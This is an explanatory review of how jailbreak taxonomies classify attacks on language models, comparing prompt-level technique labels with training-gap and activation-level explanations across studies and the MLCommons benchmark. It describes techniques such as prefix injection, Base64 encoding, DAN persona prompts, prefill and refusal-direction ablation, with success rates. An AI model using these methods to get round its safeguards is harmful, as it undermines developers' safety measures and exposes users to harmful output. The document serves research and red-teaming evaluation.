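# Do jailbreak taxonomies group attacks by surface form or by the mechanism they exploit?

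## What it means for two jailbreaks to share a mechanism

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attacker who submits a modified version of a request that the model refuses, and who succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original request. Some attackers ask the model to play a character who ignores rules. Others encode the request so that it no longer reads as plain English, bury it among harmless tasks, or append a string of apparent gibberish found by an optimization algorithm. Wei and colleagues alone tested 30 methods.

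Researchers sort jailbreaks into families, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has issued one such taxonomy. The jailbreaks in a family may exploit the same weakness in the model, or they may only have similar wording.

Models learn to refuse through training, which *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet and some of it toxic. Developers then use preference learning, in which people rank or score alternative answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. For Anthropic's version, crowdworkers picked the most helpful answers in one task, and in a separate task they tried to provoke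 harmful answers and flagged the worst. The finished model therefore retains what it learned in pretraining but also tends to decline certain requests. The preference data is much narrower than the pretraining text, and on some requests the most helpful answer is also a harmful one.

### Reading a model's internals

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the layer updates. Each layer adds to a running total called the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that many of the studies below use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers need a model's weights to record its activations, so nearly all the internal evidence on jailbreaks comes from open models, most of them small.

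A list of 4,096 numbers means little by itself, so researchers look for directions: vectors in activation space along which some concept varies. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, set out the usual recipe, the difference of means. They ran a model on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, recorded the activation *h* at one layer and one token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

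*v* = mean of *h* over harmful prompts − mean of *h* over harmless prompts

They then scaled *v* to length one. A new prompt's score is how far its activation points along *v*. What *v* tracks depends on the token position used. At the last token of the user's instruction, the recipe yields a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents the request as harmful. At the formatting tokens just before the reply, it yields a refusal direction, which tracks whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the two directions are distinct.

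A probe does a similar job. It is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property of the prompt or the response. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe on four small models, and it ranked a harmful prompt above a benign one at least 99% of the time. A result like this shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

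Steering tests whether a model uses a direction. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs (*h* + α*v*), or subtract the part of the activations that lies along it, and observe how the output changes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that removing the refusal direction stops chat models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. They also cautioned that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger", and that "refusal" was only a functional label. Probing and steering can give different results. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, report that their detector's direction was good at detecting harm but did not control refusal when they amplified it, whereas a difference of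 means did.

Clustering jailbreak prompts by their text embeddings groups them by surface form. An embedding model, usually separate from the model under attack, turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. An algorithm then groups prompts with similar lists into clusters. Since the only input is the prompt, the clusters reflect wording, format, language, length and topic. Two prompts may land in the same cluster because both mention a screenplay, even if the target model processes them differently.

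### Three things that writers call a mechanism

In much of the literature, "mechanism" means the attacker's technique. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks that range from "simple single-mechanism attacks" to compositions of several strategies, where a mechanism is something like a cipher or a role-play. Peláez-González and colleagues want a classification that goes deeper than prompt construction, so they sort attacks by the gap in training that leaves the model exposed. Researchers who study activations usually mean the step in the model's internal processing that goes wrong. *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines jailbreak mechanisms as the internal processes through which attacks get past a model's safety mechanisms.

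A single paper can use "mechanism" for both an attack's technique and its effect inside the model. Chua and colleagues chose three attacks to span the "major attack mechanism families", meaning persona framing, rewriting and code obfuscation. A few paragraphs later they report three mechanisms by which those attacks suppress internal signals. Both uses are reasonable, but inferring one from the other requires evidence, because two jailbreaks can share a technique and break different steps of the computation, or look nothing alike and break the same one.

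### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Classification by cause starts with Wei and colleagues, who proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* identifies competing objectives as one reason jailbreaks work. Developers train a single model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. In prefix injection, for example, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so instruction-following training favours obeying it. A refusal after that phrase would be unusual in pretraining text, so the model goes on to answer.

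Mismatched generalization occurs when a model has abilities that its safety training didn't cover, which can happen because pretraining includes many more kinds of text. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard scheme for writing data as letters and digits, but its safety training probably included few harmful requests in that form. The model could follow harmful requests encoded in Base64 and often did not refuse them, even when it refused the same requests in plain text.

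To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, changed one part of an attack at a time, and labelled every answer by hand. Against GPT-4, prefix injection succeeded on 22% of requests, but on only 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the agreeable phrase. Rules that forbade common refusal wording succeeded on 25%, while an inverted version of the rules succeeded on none. The evidence for mismatched generalization comes from comparing models. The Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of requests against GPT-4 but only 3% against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 91% of the outcomes were unclear, apparently because that model could not read the encoding.

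These numbers are small (22% against 6% is seven requests against two), and the evidence is indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledged, because they had no access to the models' weights. The experiments identify which part of a prompt matters, but the explanation of why it matters is an inference about training data that outsiders could not inspect. The categories also overlap. The most successful single attack on GPT-4, with a 94% success rate, combined prefix injection, refusal suppression, Base64 and several formatting demands, and so exploited both failures.

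Later authors have mostly extended the scheme. Peláez-González and colleagues added a class for mixed attacks and a third gap, lack of robustness, for areas where safety training included harmful examples but too few for the model to withstand small perturbations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the original two gaps, and tests mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model resists individually.

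### Persona framing at each level

Persona framing shows how much the three senses can differ. As a technique, it consists of wrapping a request in instructions to act as some character. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four such wrappers, divided each into a persona, a scenario and a suffix of task rules and output instructions, and tested all eight combinations on four open models. Adding the suffix to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points on average, and adding the scenario to the suffix raised it by 38.4. Adding the persona to the other two raised it by another 12.4. A ceiling effect may have reduced that last figure, but in these wrappers the persona did not account for most of the increase in compliance, even though the family is named after it.

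At the level of training, Wei and colleagues classified persona attacks under competing objectives. The best-known example, DAN, combines dense instructions about a character with a demand that the reply open in a set way, so it uses both instruction following and text prediction against safety. The classification is plausible but perhaps incomplete. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and a role-play prompt that succeeded on 75% of requests against GPT-4 succeeded on none against Claude. If more training examples can stop the attack, then it probably worked partly because safety training had included too few examples like it, which is mismatched generalization.

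To measure the internal failure, Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a benign one of the same topic and form, and took the difference between the average activations of the two sets. They then measured how much of this contrast remained inside the wrapper, from zero (none) to one (all of it). In the later layers of three models, for requests where the wrapper had overturned a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request but fell to 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the reply. When the model refused despite the wrapper, the score at those later tokens was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. So the activations still distinguish harmful from benign while the model reads the request, but much less of that distinction remains where the reply begins. Adding the missing contrast back restored refusal, in some settings completely, but the researchers tested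 this on the same requests they had used to compute the correction.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied the question without a jailbreak prompt. They extracted a direction for a compliant persona and added it to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona component at layer 20 brought the rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction (at layer 22) left it at 1.6%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal and that the persona blocks its expression in the late layers. This agrees loosely with the fading contrast, but steering is a cruder intervention than a prompt, and more than half of the steered answers were incoherent or only partly harmful.

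*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes persona jailbreaks as pushing activations away from the region of the model's default assistant character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a single internal feature distinguished persona jailbreaks from other jailbreaks with high accuracy. This is some support for treating persona jailbreaks as a real family, but a feature that detects a persona could activate without causing refusal to fail.

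Attacks that exploit the same training gap can still disrupt the model's computation at different points. Kwon studied prefill, a close relative of prefix injection in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, prefill cut refusal from 100% to 3%. It cannot have changed the model's representation of harm in the prompt, because the model computes that before it reaches the prefilled words. Restoring the harmfulness direction over the first half of the response brought refusal back to 42%, while restoring it over the second half brought refusal to only 6%. Persona framing and prefill both fit the description of competing objectives, but persona framing weakens the harmfulness signal before the reply starts, whereas prefill acts during the reply.

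### What depends on a shared cause

Developers who patch one jailbreak can expect the patch to cover related attacks only if those attacks depend on the same weakness. For example, Claude v1.3 resisted the role-play prompt completely, but the Base64 attack still succeeded on 38% of requests, and at least one of the attacks in the study worked on every request. Encoding may exploit a different gap, which would explain the Base64 result. But refusal suppression also succeeded on 16% of requests, and a related attack that restricts writing style succeeded on 25%, even though Wei and colleagues had put both under competing objectives along with role-play. Claude also refused a harmless control request in a role-play wrapper, so its training had apparently taught it to refuse the surface form of the attack.

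Reporting broad benchmark coverage after testing a few attacks from each family also assumes that the untested attacks behave like the tested ones. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks against ten models under the same conditions. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B looked the strongest, with an average attack success rate of about 9%, and 15 of the attacks never succeeded against it. But one attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%. A benchmark that omitted those two would have made the model look safe. Grouping attacks by why they work is the main protection against such an omission.

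### One attack, different models

The internal failure behind a jailbreak depends on both the attack and the model. An attacker can send the same prompt to any model, but the step that fails depends on what that model learned in training.

Chua and colleagues took harmfulness and refusal readings from two models on DAN prompts that had succeeded. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness reading stayed high and the refusal reading collapsed. In Qwen-2.5-7B, both readings were moderate to high, fairly near those for undisguised harmful requests. They regard the two models as broadly similar, which is fair for the other attacks, but "suppresses refusal and spares harmfulness" describes DAN's persona framing much better in Llama than in Qwen.

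An older paper, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), also found differences between models. It measured how far successful jailbreaks lower the harmfulness reading at the end of the instruction. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. In Qwen1.5 14B, one persona attack barely moved the reading but still succeeded 97% of the time, so it probably worked by affecting something else in that model. Chowdhury and colleagues reversed the internal change that comes with adding a persona to the other two components. Harmful compliance fell by 16.1 points in Gemma-2-9B and 3.7 in Llama, but did not fall in two Qwen models.

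Some evidence suggests that different models share the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness to jailbreaks, reports that attacks which disguise a harmful request as a benign task, such as writing code, succeed across many models. It attributes this to unaligned regions that the models share. But two models can give the same harmful answer for different internal reasons, so this transfer doesn't establish a shared internal cause. Bosco and Srinivasan offer more direct evidence. They fitted a rotation between the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and those of Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has a different architecture, and found that a harm probe trained on one model worked on the other. Removing a refusal direction mapped from one model to the other also made the target model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Models may well share the same safety signals but differ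 in which ones a given attack disrupts, so a claim that two jailbreaks share an internal failure has to name the model in which it was measured.

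## Checking what a published taxonomy sorts by

Many recent jailbreak taxonomies claim to sort attacks by mechanism. To find out which sense of the word the authors mean, it helps to set the category names aside and look at the rules for filling the categories. Three questions cover most of what matters:

1. What evidence places an attack in its category? An annotator who needs only the prompt, or a paper's account of how attackers write it, is sorting by technique. Sorting by training gap takes evidence about what safety training covered, and sorting by internal failure takes measurements from a running model.
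2. What observation would move the attack to another category? Authors often attach a causal explanation to a category. If no finding about the cause could change which attacks belong there, the explanation is an untested hypothesis.
3. What happens to an attack that combines techniques? Authors may pick one label, allow several, create a class for mixtures or leave the attack out. The choice determines whether the categories can represent an attack with more than one cause.

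Two taxonomies from 2023 openly sorted attacks by technique. Liu and colleagues put ten techniques into three families: pretending, attention shifting and privilege escalation. Rao and colleagues used categories such as orthographic techniques and instruction repetition, and linked techniques to the attacker's intent. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) calls its seven families "mechanism-oriented", but it matches its impersonation family to Liu's pretending and Rao's "cognitive hacking", and its privilege escalation family to Liu's family of the same name. For these families, the description seems to have changed more than the grouping.

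### The MLCommons taxonomy

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, set out the MLCommons taxonomy in February 2026, as version 0.7 of the consortium's jailbreak project. It covers attacks that fit in a single prompt and has four families, each with two categories:

- Perturbation attacks reword or respell a request but keep its meaning. The attacker either edits one prompt by hand or produces a change designed for reuse.
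- Encoding abuse includes Unicode and encoding tricks, and wrappers that put the request inside a structured format such as JSON.
- Overt carriers are either direct instructions to ignore the rules or role-play and template jailbreaks.
- Composition and ordering attacks either frame harmful content deceptively or split it into fragments for the model to reassemble.

Below the eight categories are seventeen leaves, such as character-level edits, and each prompt belongs to exactly one leaf.

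That one-leaf rule is one of six requirements that Maple and colleagues set for the taxonomy. The taxonomy must also cover only prompts (not, say, tampering with training data), and its top level must group attacks by mechanism instead of type of harm. Each split must use a single criterion, every category must contain attacks people can actually run, and the categories together must cover the main ways around a model's safeguards. They scored eight earlier frameworks against these requirements, and none met more than three, which is unsurprising because most of those frameworks had other purposes.

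The requirements make sense for a benchmark. If two annotators label the same prompt differently, success rates by category partly depend on who labelled the prompts. If categories shift between releases, a model might appear to improve in one category because the attacks it handles worst have moved to another. To avoid this, Maple and colleagues add new leaves for new attacks and leave earlier assignments unchanged. A company that has to justify its testing to an auditor also needs to show which kinds of attack it covered, and testing many versions of one famous role-play template would not be enough.

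Sorting attacks by activations would serve these purposes badly. Reading activations requires the model's weights, and one prompt can produce different readings in different models, as DAN did in Llama and Qwen. If an attack's category changed with the model being tested, models would be hard to compare.

#### What places an attack in its category

Maple and colleagues say that categories should reflect how a prompt bypasses safeguards, and they reject grouping by "superficial stylistic patterns". But their evidence is the prompt and published accounts of how attackers produce it. They assume no access to weights, training data or safety classifiers, and write that membership of a category "depends solely on the observable properties of the prompt".

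The MLCommons categories capture the attacker's technique, which still goes deeper than wording. Two ciphers that share no characters can belong to the same category because both hide the request in an encoding, and MLCommons notes that each mechanism can appear in many surface forms.

The split within the perturbation family shows that attacks can differ in technique yet cause the same failure inside the model. An attacker makes a "plain" perturbation by hand for one prompt, whereas a "transfer" perturbation comes from automated rewriting or sustained probing. Both categories include paraphrases, so a person and a rewriting program could produce the same sentence, and its category would depend on which of them wrote it. The model would compute the same activations either way, because the tokens are identical. The split also fits poorly with the rule about observable properties, because a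 reader can't tell from the sentence who or what wrote it.

#### What would move it

Maple and colleagues placed real attacks in a draft tree and revised it whenever an attack fit two leaves, fit none, or made a category too vague. They also merged categories that annotators could not reliably tell apart.

These checks can expose an ambiguous definition but not a leaf whose attacks work for different reasons, because the procedure doesn't involve examining what happens in the model. The taxonomy does include causal explanations. Perturbation attacks, for example, are supposed to exploit weaknesses in tokenization and keyword filters. But if researchers found that some respelled prompts succeed by weakening the refusal direction while others keep the model from representing the request as harmful at all, the rules would give no reason to separate them.

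#### What happens to combinations

When a prompt mixes techniques, annotators choose the dominant one. Maple and colleagues leave out prompts with no clearly dominant technique and reserve them for future versions. That could exclude some of the strongest attacks. Wei and colleagues' most successful single attack on GPT-4 mixed techniques, and it is hard to say which one should count as dominant.

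The technique a reader notices most may also not be the one that raises compliance the most. In the role-play wrappers that Chowdhury and colleagues broke into components, task rules and output instructions raised compliance far more than the persona did. An annotator would probably still label those wrappers as role-play. Removing one component at a time would test which technique is dominant, but the answer could differ between models.

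### What benchmark v1.0 found by category

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, later reported results from attacks chosen with the taxonomy. They sent 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven types of harm, to eight open-weight models, both as written and inside jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them.

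Role-play and template jailbreaks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas 32.8%. The rates for encoding and Unicode tricks, direct overrides and both perturbation categories were between 12.0% and 14.9%. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks succeed more often when they supply a frame that makes the request seem legitimate, or a structured container for the output, than when they change the request's surface form.

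The two most successful categories are role-play, in the overt-carrier family, and wrappers, in the encoding-abuse family. Each family also contains a category from the low-success group, direct overrides in the first and Unicode tricks in the second. So in these results, the top-level family is a poor predictor of how well an attack works. This is weak evidence about causes, since attacks that exploit the same internal failure can differ in strength, but it is a reason not to treat a family as a single weakness.

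The benchmark includes twelve attacks, with at least one from each of the eight categories, so at least four categories are represented by a single attack and at least five of the seventeen leaves by none. The result for a single-attack category describes only that attack, in the settings that worked best during development. Maple and colleagues also excluded the one content-framing attack from the analysis because their evaluator could not handle it properly.

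Testing whether the attacks in a category behave alike would require results for each attack on each model. MLCommons withholds these results and the identities of the attacks to limit misuse and to stop developers from training against the test. This decision is defensible, but it means outside readers see only one pooled number per category. The benchmark also treats attacks in the same category as somewhat interchangeable. When an attack produced an invalid prompt, the team replaced that prompt with one from a different attack in the same category. This keeps the sample balanced, but it isn't evidence that the two attacks exploit the same weakness.

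#### Why a low success rate is hard to interpret

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to decode or follow the altered prompts, that they may have recognized the jailbreak and refused it, or that the evaluator may have misread disguised answers. The benchmark results don't show which explanation is right. The low rates for encoding attacks are also hard to interpret, because a model that can't read an encoded request will look safe regardless of its safety training.

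The automated evaluator adds further uncertainty. On responses that people had already labelled, it marked 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. The second rate can't hold throughout the benchmark, because the evaluator would then mark at least 37.9% of responses in every category as unsafe, even if no attack worked, and the highest reported rate is 35.7%. The benchmark probably contains a larger share of plain refusals than the labelled set, and these are easier to judge. Whatever the reason, readers can't use the published error rates to correct the category results. The large gap between role-play and encoding may well be real, but its size is uncertain and its cause is unknown.

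### Taxonomies that name a weakness in the model

Some authors try to record why an attack works separately from how an attacker carries it out. Hong, Wu and colleagues do this in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), their survey of prompt security. They reviewed 272 papers, in a collection they last updated in May 2026, and built three linked taxonomies for attack techniques, defences and model vulnerabilities. An attack gets every label that applies. The attack taxonomy classes CodeChameleon, for example, as an encoding attack, and the vulnerability taxonomy links it to the model's handling of formats and its tendency to follow instructions whatever their source.

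This separation is useful because it lets the taxonomy show when two attacks share a technique but not a vulnerability. But Hong and colleagues assigned both labels by reading papers, and they say that an attack "plausibly" targets the vulnerabilities they list for it. They also warn that "taxonomy labels alone do not establish causality".

Some of the vulnerability labels are hard to test as they stand. "Role-play exploitation" and "psychological manipulation" mostly restate what the attacker does. "Conditional compliance" covers models that give unsafe answers only under specific conditions, a description that fits nearly any jailbreak that works on a normally refused request. The label appears on attacks as different as searches for gibberish suffixes and prompts that hide a request in fragments.

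Hong and colleagues' experiments give some evidence about whether attacks in the same category perform alike. They ran 20 attacks on 11 models with 100 harmful requests. Against hosted models with defences, attacks that transform the prompt led the other groups by 2.3 percentage points, but trailed by 1.7 when CodeChameleon was excluded. On open models, attacks that use another language model to search for a prompt led by 3.9 points, but trailed by 2.0 without GPTFUZZER. These groups contained five attacks each, more than most categories in the MLCommons benchmark can have. The gaps in that benchmark are much larger, so its ranking may depend less on any single attack, but one unusually strong attack could still account for a category's position.

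Another group-level result held up better. Hong and colleagues counted how often a model answered a harmful request when asked plainly but gave no harmful answer once an attack had rewritten it. On the five open models, this happened in 24.1% of cases for prompt transformations and 21.4% for attacks that split up or conceal a request, against less than 5% on hosted models. The difference between open and hosted models persisted whichever single attack they left out, and under two automated judges. Some transcripts show models failing to parse the rewritten request. So these attacks seem to have something in common, but it may be that they confuse small models, in which case we would learn little about which safety step fails when the attacks succeed.

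#### Weaknesses defined by training or architecture

The domain-based taxonomy of Peláez-González and colleagues sorts attacks by gaps in training, so classifying an attack depends on evidence about what a developer's safety data contained. Such evidence could change how an attack is classified, as Claude v1.3's resistance to role-play suggested for persona jailbreaks. But developers rarely publish enough of it, so annotators have to infer the gap from the prompt and from which models it works on. The separate class for mixed attacks avoids an arbitrary choice but doesn't show which gaps each attack uses.

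Zhou, Sun and Meng object in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* that most surveys describe how attackers carry out jailbreaks but explain little about why they work. Their taxonomy of 43 methods starts from four weaknesses. Two come from training, which covers some kinds of input thinly and teaches the model patterns of human behaviour that an attacker can imitate. The other two arise as the model generates text. They are attention dilution, in which extra material draws attention away from the harmful part of a prompt, and prefix dependency, in which the model continues from what it has already written without reconsidering it.

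These weaknesses sound internal, and one of them has a definition that researchers could measure. Zhou and colleagues split attention dilution into two ratios:

length ratio = length of the altered prompt ÷ length of the original request

attention ratio = attention on distracting tokens ÷ attention on harmful tokens

Anyone can compute the length ratio from the prompts, but the attention ratio requires a model, because attention here means the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. A researcher with an open model could record those weights and check whether the ratio rises when an attack succeeds. All three authors instead assigned labels by comparing each attack with the definitions, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Agreement between annotators shows that they could apply a definition consistently, but they could still agree on a wrong explanation.

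Zhou and colleagues' treatment of PAIR shows why a measurement would help. In PAIR, one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt until another model answers it. Zhou and colleagues label it partly as attention dilution because, they argue, the growing conversation history lengthens the context. When *SoK* tested PAIR, however, the repeated queries did not form a continuing conversation with the target model, so the target would not see the earlier attempts and they could not dilute its attention. PAIR might still dilute attention through the wording of its final prompt, but that explanation would need its own evidence.

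The two surveys also explain other attacks differently. For CodeChameleon, Zhou and colleagues name thin training coverage and attention dilution, while Hong and colleagues name format handling and excessive trust in instructions. For GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix, Zhou and colleagues name imitated behaviour patterns and prefix dependency, while Hong and colleagues name conditional compliance. Zhou and colleagues assign all four of their weaknesses to DRA, which hides a request in pieces, so their labels exclude none of the four as an explanation. Some of the two surveys' accounts may be compatible, since one attack can exploit several weaknesses, but neither survey contains a measurement that would show which account is right.

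### One label or several

Giarrusso and colleagues' data illustrate the trade-off between single and multiple labels. They asked 48 students to attack Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, in two-hour sessions, and collected 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. They then labelled each conversation by hand with every technique it contained. They define each family by its "primary mechanism", but their evidence is the text of the conversation. The family names are also inconsistent, because goal conflict refers to a proposed cause of failure in training, while privilege escalation describes a claim the attacker makes.

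Multiple labels preserve information that a single label would lose. When students combined prefix injection with other techniques, it succeeded in 31.1% of conversations, compared with 11.9% for the goal-conflict family it belongs to. Combining it with objective juxtaposition, which mixes legitimate and harmful goals, succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations. If each conversation could have only one label, annotators would have had to assign those six successes to one technique or exclude them. The numbers are small and come from one 7-billion-parameter model, but they are a reason to study combinations directly.

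Family success rates are harder to interpret when one conversation can count towards several families. Giarrusso and colleagues report success rates from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for data poisoning, which here means gradually corrupting the conversation's context. The counts of successful attacks across the seven families add up to 311, but only 185 conversations succeeded. A successful conversation that combined role-play with refusal suppression counts towards both families, even if only one of the techniques mattered. The rates therefore show which techniques appeared in successful attacks, but not how much each contributed.

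A single label suits a benchmark that has to count every attack once, but a survey meant to record everything an attack contains is better served by several. With either scheme, finding out why an attack works still requires experiments that vary its components separately. Multiple labels are the better starting point because they record which components to vary. A single-label benchmark could keep its counts simple and still preserve that information by also publishing the secondary techniques in each prompt.

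The taxonomies rely to different degrees on inferences about the model, but none uses its activations to classify attacks.

| Taxonomy | Evidence that places an attack | Sense of "mechanism" | Internals consulted for placement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues; Rao and colleagues (2023) | The prompt and its strategy | Attacker's technique | No |
| MLCommons 0.7, used in v1.0 (Maple and colleagues) | The prompt and published accounts of how attackers make it | Attacker's technique | No; the threat model rules out access |
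| *SoK*, attack taxonomy | Papers describing the attack | Technique, plus the access it needs | No |
| *SoK*, vulnerability taxonomy | Papers, and judgement about what the attack plausibly targets | Proposed weakness in the model | No |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | The prompt, and inference about what training covered | Gap in training | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Attack descriptions compared with formal definitions | Proposed weakness from training or text generation | No; attention appears in a definition, but the labelling procedure does not measure it |
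| Giarrusso and colleagues | Text of the conversation | Mostly technique, with some proposed causes | No |

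## Clustering jailbreaks with text embeddings and language-model labels

Giarrusso and colleagues labeled 1,364 conversations by hand, but some jailbreak collections now contain more than 100,000 prompts. Researchers usually sort collections that large by clustering text embeddings, asking a language model to assign labels, or both. Neither method uses measurements from inside the model under attack, and the resulting groups depend heavily on the analyst's choices.

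### Choosing what to embed

The simplest way to cluster jailbreaks with embeddings is to embed the whole prompt. A jailbreak usually combines a harmful request with material the attacker has added, and a single embedding has to represent both. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) study prompt injection, a related kind of attack in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. They point out that a general-purpose embedding model places texts by meaning, including topic, which doesn't necessarily match how the attacker built them. Two prompts that use unrelated techniques to ask about malware may therefore be closer together than two that use the same technique to ask about malware and tax fraud respectively.

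If a one-sentence request sits inside a template of several paragraphs, the embedding mostly reflects the template. All prompts that use the template will then have similar embeddings, even one missing the line that made the jailbreak work. Similarly, an embedding model trained on little Zulu text may put all Zulu prompts near each other, whatever technique they use.

Embedding only the text that an attack adds to a request reduces the influence of topic. Damianakis and Psounis separated the reusable template from the attacker's request where the text allowed it, but some attacks scatter the request through the prompt and leave no clean template. In *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025) subtract the plain request's embedding from the full prompt's embedding, which reduces the effect of topic without having to split the text. This probably works less well for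 encoded requests. If the embedding model can't decode the request, the full prompt's embedding contains little of the topic, so the subtraction introduces the topic with a negative sign.

Some embedding models also accept an instruction about what to represent. Damianakis and Psounis instructed one to represent how a prompt is constructed rather than the request it contains, then clustered attack templates without labels. The clusters' agreement with the categories in their taxonomy was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. Agreement was clearly lower when they used the same model without the instruction. So text clusters can follow technique to a fair degree, at least for prompt injection, but analysts shouldn't assume that they do when an embedding model is used with its default settings.

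A third option is to embed a written description of the tactic. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) does this with descriptions written by a language model. In principle, a description leaves out the prompt's topic, length and language, but the clusters then depend on how the descriptions are worded.

### From similarities to named clusters

Analysts usually compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

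cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Length" here means the vector's length, so the formula doesn't correct for differences in prompt length.

The analyst then needs a rule for turning similarities into groups, such as linking any two texts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. If the algorithm follows links from text to text, it can put dissimilar texts in the same cluster. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.75 and text B has a similarity of 0.8 with both A and C. All three texts would be in one cluster, even though the similarity between A and C can be as low as 0.28.

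*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) clusters prompts with DBSCAN, an algorithm that grows clusters through close neighbours and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. Its cut-off was a cosine distance of 0.4, which is a similarity of 0.6. This isn't necessarily looser than a threshold of 0.75 chosen for a different embedding model, because models spread texts out differently. The researchers used embeddings because prompts with the same intent can differ a lot in wording, and grouping by shared templates would have separated them. Grouping by intent suited their aim of finding the attackers' objectives and targets, but it would get in the way of grouping prompts by technique.

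Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of the Jailbreak*, clustered harmful requests using k-means, for which the analyst fixes the number of clusters in advance. They chose 14 to match their 14 categories, which are mostly kinds of cyber-attack, such as phishing and keylogging, rather than jailbreak techniques. The requests they clustered had no jailbreak around them, so the clusters can only reflect topic.

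Hossain and colleagues thought the result validated their categories, partly because some categories each fell into a single cluster. But their dataset repeats each of 125 requests 912 times, once per jailbreak strategy, and the password-cracking category has exactly 912 records, so it appears to contain a single repeated request. Identical texts have identical embeddings, so this category could not have split. Privilege escalation, another of their examples, also has 912 records, and about 90% of the records in its cluster are malware requests.

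The last step is to name the clusters. A name usually describes what most of a cluster's members have in common, but readers who see only the name will assume that it fits all of them and can miss that the cluster is mixed.

### WildTeaming, where the clusters contain descriptions

Later work still builds on WildTeaming (2024). Hossain and colleagues, for example, reused its prompt for extracting tactics. WildTeaming started with two public logs of conversations between people and chatbots, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. It then ran the prompts through Tulu2-7B, a lightly safety-trained model, and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful answer. Because the moderation tool could flag either the prompt or the chatbot's response, both filters draw on model responses, but neither identifies which part of a prompt mattered.

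The researchers then read about 200 of the prompts and wrote definitions for 35 tactics. They gave GPT-4 this list with each prompt and asked it to extract the plain request, identify every tactic, quote a passage showing each one, and define any tactic that wasn't on the list. GPT-4 found 105,438 instances of tactics, about six per prompt. The researchers embedded the definitions and merged them at a threshold of 0.75, which reduced them to 5,688 clusters. They compared definitions instead of names because tactics with very different names could have the same definition.

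A WildTeaming cluster groups sentences that describe prompts, and GPT-4 wrote most of those sentences. The cluster is thus one step further removed from the model under attack than a cluster of prompts would be. Whether two tactics share a cluster can depend on how similarly GPT-4 worded their descriptions.

The starting list probably also shaped the result. Its 35 tactics include separate entries for recasting the request as a conversation, a play script, JSON and CSV. Role-play as a sexual character and role-play as an evil chatbot are also separate entries, although they differ mainly in topic. The researchers told GPT-4 to propose a new tactic only if the list had nothing similar, so these distinctions were likely to carry over.

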